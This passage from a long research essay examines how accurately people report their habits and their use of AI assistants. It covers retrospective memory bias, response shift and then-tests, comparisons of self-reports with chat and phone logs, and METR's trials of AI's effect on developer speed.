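Defenders of the index reply that it only asks about symptoms. A patient can report a cough without knowing what is wrong with his lungs. Likewise, a person can notice that she has already opened the fridge, that it took no effort, or that it would be hard not to open it, without knowing why she did it.

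In *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, participants thought aloud as they filled in habit scales about snacking, commuting and drinking alcohol. Buyalskaya and colleagues report that only 10% of responses indicated a problem. This suggests that people can generally make sense of the questions, but they can answer fluently and still be wrong, as the choice blindness experiments showed.

A better test of self-reports is whether they predict what people do next. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* used data from two studies of toothbrushing. A model that calculated each person's habit strength from past brushing predicted the next day's brushing better than a model based on survey answers. Simple summaries of past brushing predicted it just as well as the habit model did.

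Lally's curve is some evidence for the scales, because the volunteers' ratings rose in an orderly way, which would be very unlikely if people had no sense of their own automaticity. But the volunteers knew they were supposed to be forming a habit, and may have expected their scores to go up. Lally and colleagues found no link between how often people filled in the questionnaire and the shape of their curve, so repeated asking probably didn't inflate the ratings. They acknowledge that their results depend on the scale and call for more objective measures.

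The defenders of the scales and Mazar and Wood can both be right, because they ask people different questions. People can answer "Do you do this without thinking?" by noticing a symptom of habit, but to answer "Why do you do this?" they have to weigh causes against each other. A coffee drinker might agree that she makes her morning cup on autopilot and, two questions later, say that she drinks it because she is tired.

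### Opening the assistant

With an AI assistant, the cue could be an awkward email, an error message, a blank page or the arrival of Friday's figures. The reward could be a usable answer or relief at no longer being stuck. It usually comes within seconds, before anyone knows whether the answer is good. The analyst gets her reward when the blank page fills with text, several hours before the committee reads it. A weakly argued draft may therefore strengthen the habit as much as a strongly argued one, unless she spots the weakness straight away.

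Habit probably influences opening the assistant more than using it. Gardner distinguishes starting a behaviour by habit from carrying it out by habit. In his example, someone who cycles to work every morning sets off without deciding to, but pays attention on the road. The analyst may likewise open the assistant automatically and then think carefully about what to type. This could make the habit harder to notice, because she remembers the careful thinking rather than the automatic opening.

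| Use of an assistant | Likely to be habitual? |
|---|---|
| Accepting short code suggestions many times an hour | Yes, since the act is brief, frequent and rewarded at once |
| Opening a chatbot whenever an awkward email arrives | Yes for the opening, less so for writing the request |
| Asking for a first draft every Friday | Possibly, though repetitions are few |
| Working through an unfamiliar legal problem | Mostly deliberate, since the problem is new and needs attention |
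| Doing a tax return once a year | Deliberate, since there is almost no repetition |

These judgements come from general research on habit, not measurements of AI users. The Friday memo is a borderline case. From the bad week in April to the following January, the analyst asks for a draft or an outline about 38 times. If each Friday counted as much as a day in Lally's study, and the study's median constants applied to her, she would be about 80% of the way from her starting score to her plateau. But nobody in that study repeated a behaviour weekly, and a week's gap may undo some of the gain. She may have a much stronger habit of asking about emails, and be unlikely to think of mentioning it in a survey.

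Studies of AI users offer some evidence on whether asking the AI becomes a habit, but they don't settle it. The software practitioners surveyed by de Souza Santos and colleagues had made assistants part of their routine, but people can follow a routine deliberately. The five-week experiment that Suh and colleagues built on was long enough for many habits to get well under way, but it measured dependence, not habit. Yu and colleagues found that AI use leads to more AI use, which would be expected if habits were forming, but also if people were discovering that the assistant was useful.

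To test more directly whether the cue itself sets off the request, researchers could adapt the stale-popcorn test by giving regular users a task they know the assistant does badly. If they still open the assistant at their own desk, but not on an unfamiliar computer, habit is a likely reason. Consistent timing can also be a sign of habit. In *Identifying App-Based Meditation Habits and the Associated Mental Health Benefits*, people who opened a meditation app at similar times on consecutive days were more likely to keep using it, even after the researchers allowed for how often and how long they used it.

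Questionnaires could also be improved by naming the cue that triggers the habit. De Wit and colleagues include it in the statement that people rate, as in "doing squats when I wake up is something I do automatically". A survey about AI could likewise ask about opening the assistant when an awkward email arrives, instead of about "using AI". It should also specify whether it means opening the assistant or writing the request, since respondents may assume either.

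Slips may be the easiest sign for users to report, because a slip interrupts them. The analyst may not remember how she came to start 38 memos from an AI draft, but she may well remember the Friday she found herself opening the service even though she knew it was down.

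## Why do people miss a change that happens slowly?

The analyst changed how she writes her memos over most of a year, unlike a slip, which happens on a particular Friday. To report that change, she has to reconstruct how she worked last January and compare it with how she works now, but her standard for comparison may also have changed since then.

### Working back from the present

In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people recall their past selves in two steps. They first assess how they are now. Then they infer what they were like before, using a theory, usually unspoken, about whether that sort of thing changes. If the analyst thinks of her way of writing as a settled trait, she will conclude that she wrote last January much as she does today.

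Schwarz (2007), in *Retrospective and Concurrent Self-Reports*, gives the example of a woman asked how bad her pain was last week. She may start from today's pain and look for a reason to think last week was different. If she can't think of one, she reports today's pain. In *Why Researchers Should Think "Real-Time"* (2011), Schwarz adds that people who do adjust for change usually adjust too little, because they think their behaviour is more stable than it is.

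Slow changes may be easy to miss because no memorable event, such as a new job or a broken wrist, gives people a reason to think they used to work differently. The analyst had no such event between the Fridays when she asked for an outline and the Fridays when she asked for a full draft. Repetition also makes recall harder. According to Schwarz, many similar occasions blend into a general idea of how they go, and people can no longer retrieve the individual ones. The analyst could probably describe how she usually writes a memo, but not how she wrote the second one in March.

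Researchers who have compared people's recollections with their earlier answers have found that people remember the past as more like the present than it was. Schwarz reports this for income and for the use of tobacco, marijuana and alcohol. In a 1985 study, people with chronic pain kept daily diaries and then recalled the past week. Those in a lot of pain when they answered overestimated the week's pain, and those in little pain underestimated it.

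*Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy* (Stroom, 2025) found a similar pattern in people's accounts of their work. In June 2020, 772 Dutch people who worked from home rated their productivity, their stress and three other aspects of their lives. In November they rated the same things again, both as they were then and as they remembered them being in June. Among people whose ratings allowed a comparison, 60% to 81%, depending on the measure, recalled a June rating that was closer to their November rating than to their original one.

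Stroom concludes that people still recall trends well, because their ratings of June and of March were off by similar amounts. But nobody had rated March at the time, so for that month he could only compare one recollection with another. When he compared recollections of June with the present, the results were mixed. People correctly recalled that their relations with colleagues and their satisfaction outside work had declined. For stress, their recollections implied a marked change since June, but the original ratings showed no significant change. A survey that asks AI users how they have changed since last year also relies on comparing recollections with the present.

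### Changes that never happened

People who expect a change can remember one that did not happen. In a 1984 experiment by Michael Conway and Ross, students took a study-skills course that did not improve their skills on any objective measure. Afterwards they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, even though they had incentives to recall those ratings accurately. Schwarz's explanation is that the students assumed the course had worked and inferred that they must have been worse before it. If a company trains its staff to use an AI assistant and then asks how much they have improved, they could report great progress even if they had made none.

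A belief can also distort some memories but not others. In a 1989 study that Schwarz describes, women kept daily diaries of their moods and physical symptoms, and later recalled how they had felt on a particular day. Women who regarded menstruation as distressing remembered feeling worse on a menstrual day than they had written in the diary. The belief did not bias their memory of other days, so generally poor memory can't explain the error.

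People may invent a decline in the same way. In *Relationships Between Self-Rated Health at Three Time Points*, people in every age group remembered their health five years earlier as better than people five years younger rated their current health. They may know that health worsens with age and work backwards from that. The researchers also suggest that people forget the bad parts of the past or grow more tolerant of health problems.

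Beliefs about AI could bias self-reports in either direction. A user who is convinced that chatbots dull the mind may remember having been sharper than they were. Another who thinks of the assistant as a better spellchecker may assume that nothing important has changed. Surveying more people won't cancel out these errors unless the two beliefs are equally common and equally strong.

Interviewers can help people remember better by using an event history calendar, which Schwarz recommends. People first mark periods and events in their lives, then place the behaviour being studied among them, correcting earlier answers as they go. After marking the bad week in April, the analyst might remember that until then she had started every memo from the week's figures. However, the method takes a lot of interview time and can't recover what she has completely forgotten. Schwarz thinks the only reliable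 way to measure change is to ask people about the present at two different times.

Even when people rate themselves twice, the ratings are comparable only if they use the scale in the same way both times. The difference between two imprecise ratings is also less precise than either rating.

### A scale that moves

In 1979 George Howard and colleagues evaluated a programme that was supposed to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards than they had beforehand, although in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Howard suggested that the programme had changed their standards for what counts as dogmatic, and called this a response shift.

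Health researchers took up the idea of response shift because some patients with life-threatening diseases reported a stable or even improving quality of life. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz later distinguished three forms of it. The medical examples below come from *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021), and the AI examples are hypothetical.

| Form | What changes | Medical example | Example with an AI assistant |
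|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The standard behind the numbers | After the agony of a kidney stone, a patient rates the same back pain 3 instead of 5 | After meeting someone who can't answer an email without AI, a user rates the same dependence 3 instead of 5 |
| Reprioritisation | How much each part counts | After a disabling car crash, relationships matter more to a person's quality of life than physical functioning | A programmer stops caring whether she can write routine code alone, and judges her independence by her design decisions |
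| Reconceptualisation | What the thing itself means | After depression, a person counts exhaustion as part of mental health | "Dependent" used to mean using AI every day, and now means panicking when it is down |

Vanier and colleagues treat these three forms as explanations of response shift. By their definition, response shift occurs whenever a change in people's answers is not fully explained by a change in what the questions are meant to measure. A researcher can therefore look for the mismatch first and work out its cause later.

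A year of gradually increasing AI use is less certain to change the standard by which people rate themselves. In Vanier and colleagues' model, response shift begins with an experience powerful enough to affect how people understand the questions. They allow that the experience can build up over time, but their main examples are sudden, such as a cancer diagnosis or a car accident.

### Two ratings of 5

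Suppose that Anna, a purchasing manager at a hospital, asks an assistant which supplier to choose for each order. Once a year, a survey asks her to rate from 0 to 10 how much she relies on its advice without checking. She answers by comparing the share of her decisions that she leaves unchecked with the share that she would call a 10:

rating = 10 × (share she leaves unchecked ÷ share she would call a 10)

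In the first year she leaves 20% of her decisions unchecked. She would rate herself 10 if she left 40% unchecked, so her rating is 10 × 20/40 = 5. A year later she leaves 50% unchecked, but she has since met managers who check nothing, and she would now rate herself 10 only if she left 100% unchecked. Her rating is therefore 10 × 50/100 = 5. She has answered honestly both times, and her rating is the same even though the share of decisions she leaves unchecked has more than doubled.

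If the survey now asks her to rate the previous year again, she uses her new scale and gives it 10 × 20/100 = 2, so the change is 3 points. Three points is not the only correct answer, because on her old scale this year's reliance would score 12.5, above the maximum of 10. But she gives last year a 2 only if she remembers the 20%. If she starts from the present, as Ross would expect, she may think she left 45% unchecked last year. She then gives last year 4.5, and the change shrinks to half a point.

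Her colleague Ben left 50% of his decisions unchecked in both years and has always thought that only 100% would deserve a 10, so he also rates himself 5 both times. But he has read that AI makes people careless, and he wrongly remembers checking much more last year.

| | Actual share, last year → now | Share remembered for last year | Ratings, last year → now | Last year, rated again now | Apparent change |
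|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, if she remembers correctly | 20% → 50% | 20% | 5 → 5 | 2 | 3 points |
| Anna, if she misremembers | 20% → 50% | 45% | 5 → 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 points |
| Ben | 50% → 50% | 20% | 5 → 5 | 2 | 3 points |

When Anna remembers correctly, she gives the same three answers as Ben, so a researcher with only their answers could not tell that she has changed and he hasn't.

### Rating the past again

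Psychologists call this kind of second rating a then-test. Howard proposed that people take it immediately after rating their present state, so that they would presumably use the same standard for both. He treated the difference between these two ratings as the real change, and the difference between the then-test and the original rating as the response shift.

Ross's theory suggests the reverse, as Norman (2003) points out in *Hi! How are you?*: the original rating is sound and the later one is distorted. Stroom's results show how hard it can be to choose between the two theories. He treats the gap between the original and recalled June ratings as a memory error. But someone with a perfect memory would also have given June and November similar ratings in November if her stress had stayed the same while the scale she used to rate it had shifted.

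The best argument for the then-test is that people sometimes can't know what a scale covers until they have moved further along it. In the research for *Developing a patient-centered outcome measure for complementary and alternative medicine therapies II*, some participants were surprised by how well they came to feel. One said, "I never knew that I could feel like this". Their first ratings can hardly have allowed for a state they had never imagined. Similarly, someone who has used an assistant only to fix commas may not be able to imagine what a dependence rating of 10 would be like.

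A then-test can also make a change look smaller. In an illustrative dialogue in *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology*, a patient rates his pain 8 before treatment and 5 after it. Looking back, he decides that the 8 should have been a 6, which cuts his improvement from 3 points to 1.

Conway and Ross's experiment is a problem for defenders of the then-test. If the course had only raised the students' standards, they should have lowered their ratings of their past and present skills alike, and seen no improvement. Instead, they thought they had been worse before, although their skills had not improved on objective measures. Relying on their later ratings would therefore have made an ineffective course look effective.

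*Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* examined the then-test more directly by comparing how patients explained their answers to each questionnaire. Patients' reasoning generally differed more between the then-test and their present rating than between their original and present ratings, although the then-test is supposed to make them apply the same standard. In the then-test, they also often described their original condition differently than they had at the time, or thought of a different period. The researchers note that these problems were most notable for questions about overall health, overall quality of life and trouble taking a short walk, perhaps because these leave a lot of room for interpretation. The question "How dependent are you on AI?" is at least as open to interpretation.

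In other settings the choice of method makes little difference. In *Assessment of two different types of bias*, medical students looking back on their earlier performance in a then-test rated it slightly lower than they had at the time. The effect size was below 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect, and the two methods' estimates of the students' progress differed by only 3.3% on average. The gap could be larger for dependence, which people aren't taught and rarely set out to acquire.

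Then-tests have found more widespread shifts among patients. *Item response theory and factor analysis*, a study of 381 breast cancer patients, found significant recalibration on 11 of 22 aspects of health and quality of life six months after surgery. But some of these shifts could be memory errors, like Ben's. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* tried to correct for such errors among older hospital patients and concluded that these errors probably affect then-tests.

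Asking people to recall the number they gave the first time may not separate the two problems. Vanier and colleagues report that experts disagree about what it means when people get the number wrong. Some attribute the error to memory, while others see it as evidence of response shift, because a person who now uses the scale differently can't work out her old answer.

*Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* objects that some researchers use doubts about the then-test to dismiss evidence that people's scales change, even though the same influences can affect ordinary ratings of life satisfaction. A more concrete question, such as how many of her last ten orders Anna had checked, would help with part of the problem because she would not have to decide for herself what a rating of 10 means. She would still need a good memory to answer the same question about last year.

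### Checking the scale with statistics

Researchers can also test whether a questionnaire measures the same thing at two different times, a property called measurement invariance. A questionnaire has it if people with the same underlying level of dependence give the same answers on both occasions, apart from random error. A common method assumes that each answer depends on the underlying level in this way:

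answer = a + b × (underlying dependence) + random error

Here *a* is the expected answer when the underlying level of dependence is zero, and *b* is how strongly the answer rises with dependence. Researchers estimate *a* and *b* for each question on both occasions and test whether they have changed. A change in *a* suggests that people have recalibrated, while a change in *b* suggests that the question has become more or less central to what the questionnaire measures.

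Suppose a group of users report checking less, opening the assistant sooner and feeling more lost without it, but give the same answer as last year to "I am dependent on AI". The test would flag the last question because its answers didn't change with the others. This comparison needs several questions, such as the five Suh and colleagues used to record a rise in dependence over 14 months, so it can't be made with a single question like Anna's.

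The test compares questions with one another, so some of them have to keep their meaning. If people become equally lenient on every question, all their answers fall together, which looks like a real drop in dependence. If dependence rises at the same time, the two changes can cancel out and the questionnaire will show no change. Vanier and colleagues note that a failed test does not prove that people's understanding has changed, since a different order of questions or practice with the questionnaire can have the same effect.

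### When everyone changes together

Anna's scale moved because she compared herself with managers who checked nothing. Patients often make similar comparisons. *Response shifting* (2026), a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies of health, links recalibration to patients' comparisons with people in poorer health and with their own earlier health.

Suppose the pension fund employs 20 analysts, and over a year the typical analyst goes from having AI draft a tenth of each memo to having it draft seven tenths. If our analyst has kept pace with the others, she is in the middle of the group both times. Asked in a survey whether she relies on AI more than her colleagues do, she can truthfully answer "about the same" both times. Changes to the software may also change what she considers ordinary use. If a new version of the assistant offers a full draft as soon as she pastes in the figures, accepting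 it may feel like ordinary use of the product.

People also judge themselves against what seems typical, even when a question does not mention anyone else. In a 1992 experiment that Schwarz describes, 60 patients at a German mental health clinic reported how often they had each of 17 symptoms. Some chose from options that ran from "never" to "more than twice a month", and on average 39% reported having a symptom more than twice a month. Among others, whose options ran from "twice a month or less" to "several times a day", an average of 62% did. Schwarz attributes the difference to people assuming that the middle options describe the average person and placing themselves accordingly.

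The options mattered most for the vaguest symptom, sensitivity to changes in the weather, where the figures were 21% and 75%, compared with 42% and 50% for excessive sweating. Relying on AI without checking is probably closer to sensitivity to the weather, because it is hard to say what counts as an instance. So if a survey team adds higher options as AI use spreads, a user who relies on AI much more than last year might tick the middle box again.

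In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal. Each generation notices only the decline since then and misses the much larger loss over a century. Similarly, a graduate who joins the pension fund this year may think that memos have always started from an AI draft. She can truthfully report that nothing has changed since she arrived. As older analysts retire, the fund's staff surveys could show no change even though nobody has misremembered anything.

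The idea fits a workforce with turnover better than one person who changes over a year. It is fairly easy to see why newcomers don't miss what they never saw, but harder to show that people forget what they saw themselves. Researchers who ask older and younger fishermen about past catches run into the problem that Ross described. An old man who believes the sea is emptier now may exaggerate how full it used to be, so they need catch records from the time to check his account. The analyst's account would be easier to check, since last January's memos are probably still on her computer.

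## How closely do people's accounts of their use match the records?

Besides last January's memos, the analyst's AI assistant probably holds evidence of how she used to work, since most assistants store what users type and when. Researchers call these data usage records, logs or telemetry, and can check people's accounts of their own use against them. They have done this most often with phones and social media.

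### Phones and social media

Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined 106 results from 47 studies that had both self-reports and usage records. Sixty-six of the results were correlations between people's reported and recorded use of a device or service, and these averaged 0.38.

A correlation only shows whether people who report more use also use more. Everyone could exaggerate tenfold without lowering it. In one study of 45 people, the correlation was 0.87, although they reported an average of 73 minutes of use and the records showed an average of 4.

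Parry and colleagues found that the average answer came within 5% of the average in the records in only 3 of 49 comparisons. People overestimated their use in 23 comparisons and underestimated it in another 23, so researchers can't correct a survey by scaling all the answers up or down. Individual answers are probably less accurate than these averages suggest, since one person's overestimate can cancel out another's underestimate.

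The other 40 results came from questionnaires about problematic use, which ask about such things as using a phone too much. Scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with recorded use, so a high score is poor evidence of heavy use. Heavy use is also poor evidence of a problem, because someone can spend hours a day on a phone without any trouble, so the weak correlation doesn't prove the questionnaires wrong.

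People find it hardest to recall acts that are frequent, short and mixed in with other activities. Much media use is very brief and often happens while people are doing something else. Someone who glances at her phone while the kettle boils has little reason to remember it as a separate event. If a survey asks how often she did this last week, she has to estimate, as the Danes did when reporting how often they had washed their hands.

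People may find it harder to estimate how often they use something than how long they use it. In *Beyond Self-Report*, Andrews, Ellis and colleagues (2015) tracked 23 people's phone use for two weeks. Participants' estimates of their time on the phone were adequate as a rough measure, but their estimates of how many times a day they used it did not correlate with the records. With so few participants, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

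According to *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), a paper on TikTok, earlier research found that Facebook users overestimate the time they spend there and underestimate how often they visit. Parry and colleagues' pooled results showed the same tendency, but the difference between estimates of time and counts could have been due to chance.

Requests to an assistant are often just as brief and scattered. Between two emails, an office worker might ask it for a shorter version of a sentence, reject the result and ask again. He may well have forgotten this by Friday, and if he remembers, he still has to decide whether to count it as one use or two.

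### What a correlation of 0.38 costs

A correlation of 0.38 means that about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in one measure goes along with variation in the other. If both measures follow a bell curve, researchers who pick two people at random and guess that the one who reports more use is the heavier user will be right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Errors in reported use also make its effects harder to see. Suppose that people's actual use of AI has a correlation of 0.5 with how far their unaided writing has declined. If a survey measures use by asking, and people's errors have nothing to do with their writing, the survey will find a much weaker relationship:

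observed correlation = 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19

AI use now appears to account for less than 4% of the variation in decline, instead of 25%. A study would need about 215 people, instead of 29, to have an 80% chance of detecting the relationship at the usual significance threshold. A small survey that finds no link between AI use and deskilling is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

The calculation assumes that the records are perfectly accurate, and its 0.38 figure comes from research on phones and social media. It also fails if people's errors are related to what the researchers are studying. Parry and colleagues cite research in which people's accuracy depended on their well-being and how much they used the technology. People who worry about their writing might, for example, pay more attention to their AI use and so report more of it. A survey would then find a link between use and worry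 even if worried people used AI no more than anyone else.

If the accuracy of self-reports depends on the amount of use, it may change as a person's use grows. A user who reports five hours a week two years in a row could be overestimating in the first year and underestimating in the second.

### Predicted and actual use of AI

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined whether people use AI more often than they expect to. Their three studies had 2,691 participants in total and used 24 simple tasks that people can do in under five minutes without help. Half were very easy, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. The other half were harder versions, such as naming five medallists.

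In the first study, 498 people each did four tasks with a chatbot available on the same page, and they used it for 47% of the tasks. A separate group, who only read the tasks and said how they would prefer to do them, chose AI for 33%. The gap was wider for the easy versions (38% actual use against 20% stated preference) than for the harder ones (57% against 46%). For five of the tasks, an average of only 2.3% of the second group chose AI, but between 21% and 54% of the people who did those tasks used it.

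The predictions and the behaviour came from different people, so the study can't show that any individual misjudged herself. People who can't predict what they will do may also still remember it accurately afterwards. The question asked what people would prefer, which is not quite the same as what they expected to do. The researchers also counted a single prompt as use, although some participants were only curious or wanted to check an answer.

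The people who did the tasks also had a chatbot directly below the answer box, which may have tempted them in a way that people reading a description did not foresee. This would explain some of the gap, but would also make the result more relevant to daily life, because many assistants are now built into the programs people write in. People answering a survey about AI use may not think of how often that leads them to click.

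The second study suggests another reason for the extra use. A sample of 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take and how much mental effort they would need. Another sample of 1,001 did the tasks, either alone or with AI, as the researchers decided at random. (The samples had 307 people in common.)

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
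| **Time saved by AI** | **55.7 seconds** | **7.5 seconds** |
| Effort alone (7-point scale) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| **Effort saved by AI** | **0.90** | **0.62** |

People judged fairly well how long they would need alone, but expected to be about twice as fast with AI as they actually were. The 7.5 seconds they saved with AI could be due to chance, and on the easy tasks AI slowed them down by 10 seconds. They expected to save only about 11 seconds with another person's help, so they don't simply overrate any kind of help.

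People correctly predicted how much effort they would need with AI, but overestimated how much they would need without it.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but a newer one might not have changed the times much because more than half of the time went into writing prompts, even though participants copied 41% of them straight from the instructions. People also make this mistake on tasks that aren't trivial. In a trial by the evaluator METR, professional software developers expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down.

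In the third study, 592 people began by doing two tasks with AI, doing two tasks alone, or filling in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. People who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone. Those who had started alone used it about as much as those who had filled in the questionnaire, so the difference seems to come from having used AI, not from having practised without it.

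The people who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, even though participants who chose AI for the later tasks took about 7 seconds longer than those who didn't. The study took place in one session, so it can't show that a habit had formed, and Yu and colleagues note that people may have just kept working the way they started. But the result counts against the idea that people will correct their beliefs about AI just by using it. People who always use AI for a task don't find out how long it would take them alone.

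### Answers compared with browsing histories and chats

A few researchers have compared people's accounts of their past AI use with records. Emily McKinley and colleagues collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the general public. According to Dolan (2025), in *Most people rarely use AI*, visits to AI sites made up about 1% of the students' browsing and 0.44% of the general public's. The researchers asked only the general public to estimate their AI use, and found a moderate correlation between the estimates and the records. Studies of phones and social media have found roughly the same. However, the histories covered only Chrome, so an accurate estimate from someone who mostly used a phone app could have looked wrong.

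People may find it easier to report how much they use an assistant than what they do with it. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared survey answers from 24 people with 24 ChatGPT histories that users had exported and donated to researchers. The two sources gave similar figures for sessions per day and minutes per session, and the survey figure for sessions per week was only slightly higher.

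Respondents tended to report longer prompts than the histories showed. As the typical prompt length, "a short paragraph" was 54 percentage points more common in the survey, while "one short sentence" was 42 points more common in the histories. The typical respondent named two kinds of task, but the typical history contained four. Voncken suggests that people remember their longer, more elaborate prompts and forget the one-line follow-ups.

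The thesis did not link people's answers to their own histories, so it can't show how accurate each person was, and its sample of 24 is small. The software that sorted prompts by type of task also made many mistakes. The result on prompt length is more reliable because it only required counting words.

Even a count of the analyst's conversations taken from the records would miss the change in how she works. To detect gradual dependence, researchers would have to look at what she typed.

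People may also forget things they do only rarely. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) studied people who take part in online research for pay. Of 504 participants asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. Another 1,996 reported only how many statements on a list were true of them, so nobody could tell which ones applied. This method gave an estimate of 14.2%. But among 408 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories, 68.4% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once.

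Part of the gap arises because all the donors used ChatGPT at least weekly, while only about 63% of the people surveyed did. But if the survey's weekly users resembled the donors, about 43% of the whole survey sample would have used AI for a study even if nobody else had, which is still three times as many as admitted it under the more private method.

Embarrassment is probably not the whole explanation, since the added privacy did not clearly raise the figure. The donors had taken part in an average of about 1,700 studies each, and ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of them. Many people could have forgotten, or thought that getting help with one question didn't count. The 68.4% may also be too high, because software classified which chats had helped with a study, and a single error was enough to count a non-user as a user.

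Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, compared answers and records more directly, using both from the same 52 people, all regular users of ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. The participants ranked eight ways of using AI by how often they used each. Four were requests for a verdict, such as what to do or whether a boss was being unfair, and four were requests for help with one's own thinking, such as a list of options to choose from. They then uploaded their chat histories to a tool that sorted 140,834 messages into the same eight categories.

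Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most common use, when random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers. Most of the errors understated how often participants asked AI for some kind of verdict. When asking for a verdict was among a participant's three most common uses, the participant left it out or ranked it near the bottom 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other kinds of use. Asking AI to make a decision came third in the participants' own rankings but first in the records.

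Many participants seem not to have known this, since 35 of them expressed surprise at the results. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Some may have known but preferred not to say so, because "help me work it out myself" sounds better than "tell me what to think or do".

Some of the mismatch could also arise because participants interpreted the categories differently from how the software applied them. In a test, the software's category matched a human expert's only about 73% of the time. Nearly all the participants accepted the analysis as accurate, but people in the choice blindness experiments also accepted choices they had never made as their own, so the participants' agreement is weaker support than it seems. The tool did at least show them examples from their own messages.

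In the chat records, the odds that a given participant was asking for a verdict when they asked a personal question also rose gradually, by about 40% a year. Cheng and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had noticed the change. Someone who says she mostly uses AI to explore her options may be accurately describing how she used it two years ago.

### When the records mislead

People's answers can be accurate even when they don't match the records. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web* (2025), a study of teachers in Sierra Leone, more teachers reported using a chatbot than its logs showed. They may have exaggerated to please the people who ran the project. But 40% of them said they had shared their phones so that other teachers could use the chatbot. A teacher who borrowed a phone could truthfully report use that appeared in the logs as the owner's.

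Records from a single service can also miss much of what a person does. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, 76.5% of donors used another AI service more than once a month, and their ChatGPT histories included none of that use. Parry and colleagues warn that phone-tracking software may count an app running in the background as one in use. If the records are inaccurate, the correlation of 0.38 understates how accurate people's answers are.

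Sometimes the answers and the records are both right but measure different things. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT histories from 300 people and asked them what they mainly used it for. Learning and education was the most common answer in the survey, at 71% of respondents, while health was the most common topic in the chats, at 10.1%. These figures don't conflict, because many people can use ChatGPT for learning while the chats are spread over so many subjects that health is still the most common.

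*Relationship Between Generative AI Use and Life Satisfaction*, a study of adults in Hong Kong, cites moderate correlations between self-reports and records to support asking people how long they use AI each day. That question is reasonable for a large survey that only needs to tell groups of light users from groups of heavy ones. It is much less suitable for tracking change in one person, especially since its highest option in the Hong Kong survey was more than two hours a day.

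People can also report things that no record contains. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* used TikTok's records of what people did, but asked them how they felt about it, because identifying addiction required knowing their feelings. Asking is also the easiest way to distinguish someone who happily spends two hours a day with an assistant from someone who spends the same time after several failed attempts to cut down.

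Some studies therefore collect both self-reports and usage records, though people who agree to donate their chats may not be typical users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers asked users whether ChatGPT was more like a tool or a companion, and linked the answers to their records. The analyst's records would show about 38 requests for an outline or a draft, but she would have to tell the researchers whether she had decided what to argue before she sent them.

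## Can people tell how much an AI is helping them?

The analyst's records can show what she asked the AI for, but not the memo she would have written alone that Friday. Researchers can approximate that comparison by randomly choosing which tasks people may use AI for, then checking the results against how much people believe it helped them.

### Sixteen programmers

The AI evaluator METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, well-known software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task.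 When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they estimated a cut of 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. With so few developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but even the low end of the confidence interval is a 2% slowdown.

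The developers could judge reasonably well how long tasks took, but not how much difference AI had made. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual task times, with or without AI, and the researchers calculated the slowdown from times the developers had reported for each task.

The developers had little evidence for judging how AI affected their speed. Each did about 15 tasks, each only once. If the standard deviation of a developer's task times is 60% of their average, and he compares eight tasks done with AI to eight done without, chance alone will typically shift the result by about 30 percentage points. He could therefore miss a 19% slowdown even if he remembered exactly how long every task took.

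But chance would have led some developers to guess too high and others too low, so their average estimate should have been near the truth. Instead it stayed close to their forecast. Conway and Ross's students likewise remembered the improvement they had expected from their course. People who had done none of the tasks also overestimated the savings. After reading a description of the trial, 34 economists predicted savings of 39% and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%. The developers' estimates may have come from the same general belief about AI, lowered a little by experience.

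### Faster tools and untested beliefs

The slowdown occurred with tools from early 2025 in a setting that didn't suit them. Becker and colleagues found signs that AI helped less because the developers knew their projects well and the projects were large.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both results are also consistent with a small slowdown, but the researchers think the true speedup is larger, because the trial missed many of the tasks where developers expected AI to help most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent reanalysis, found speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on context.

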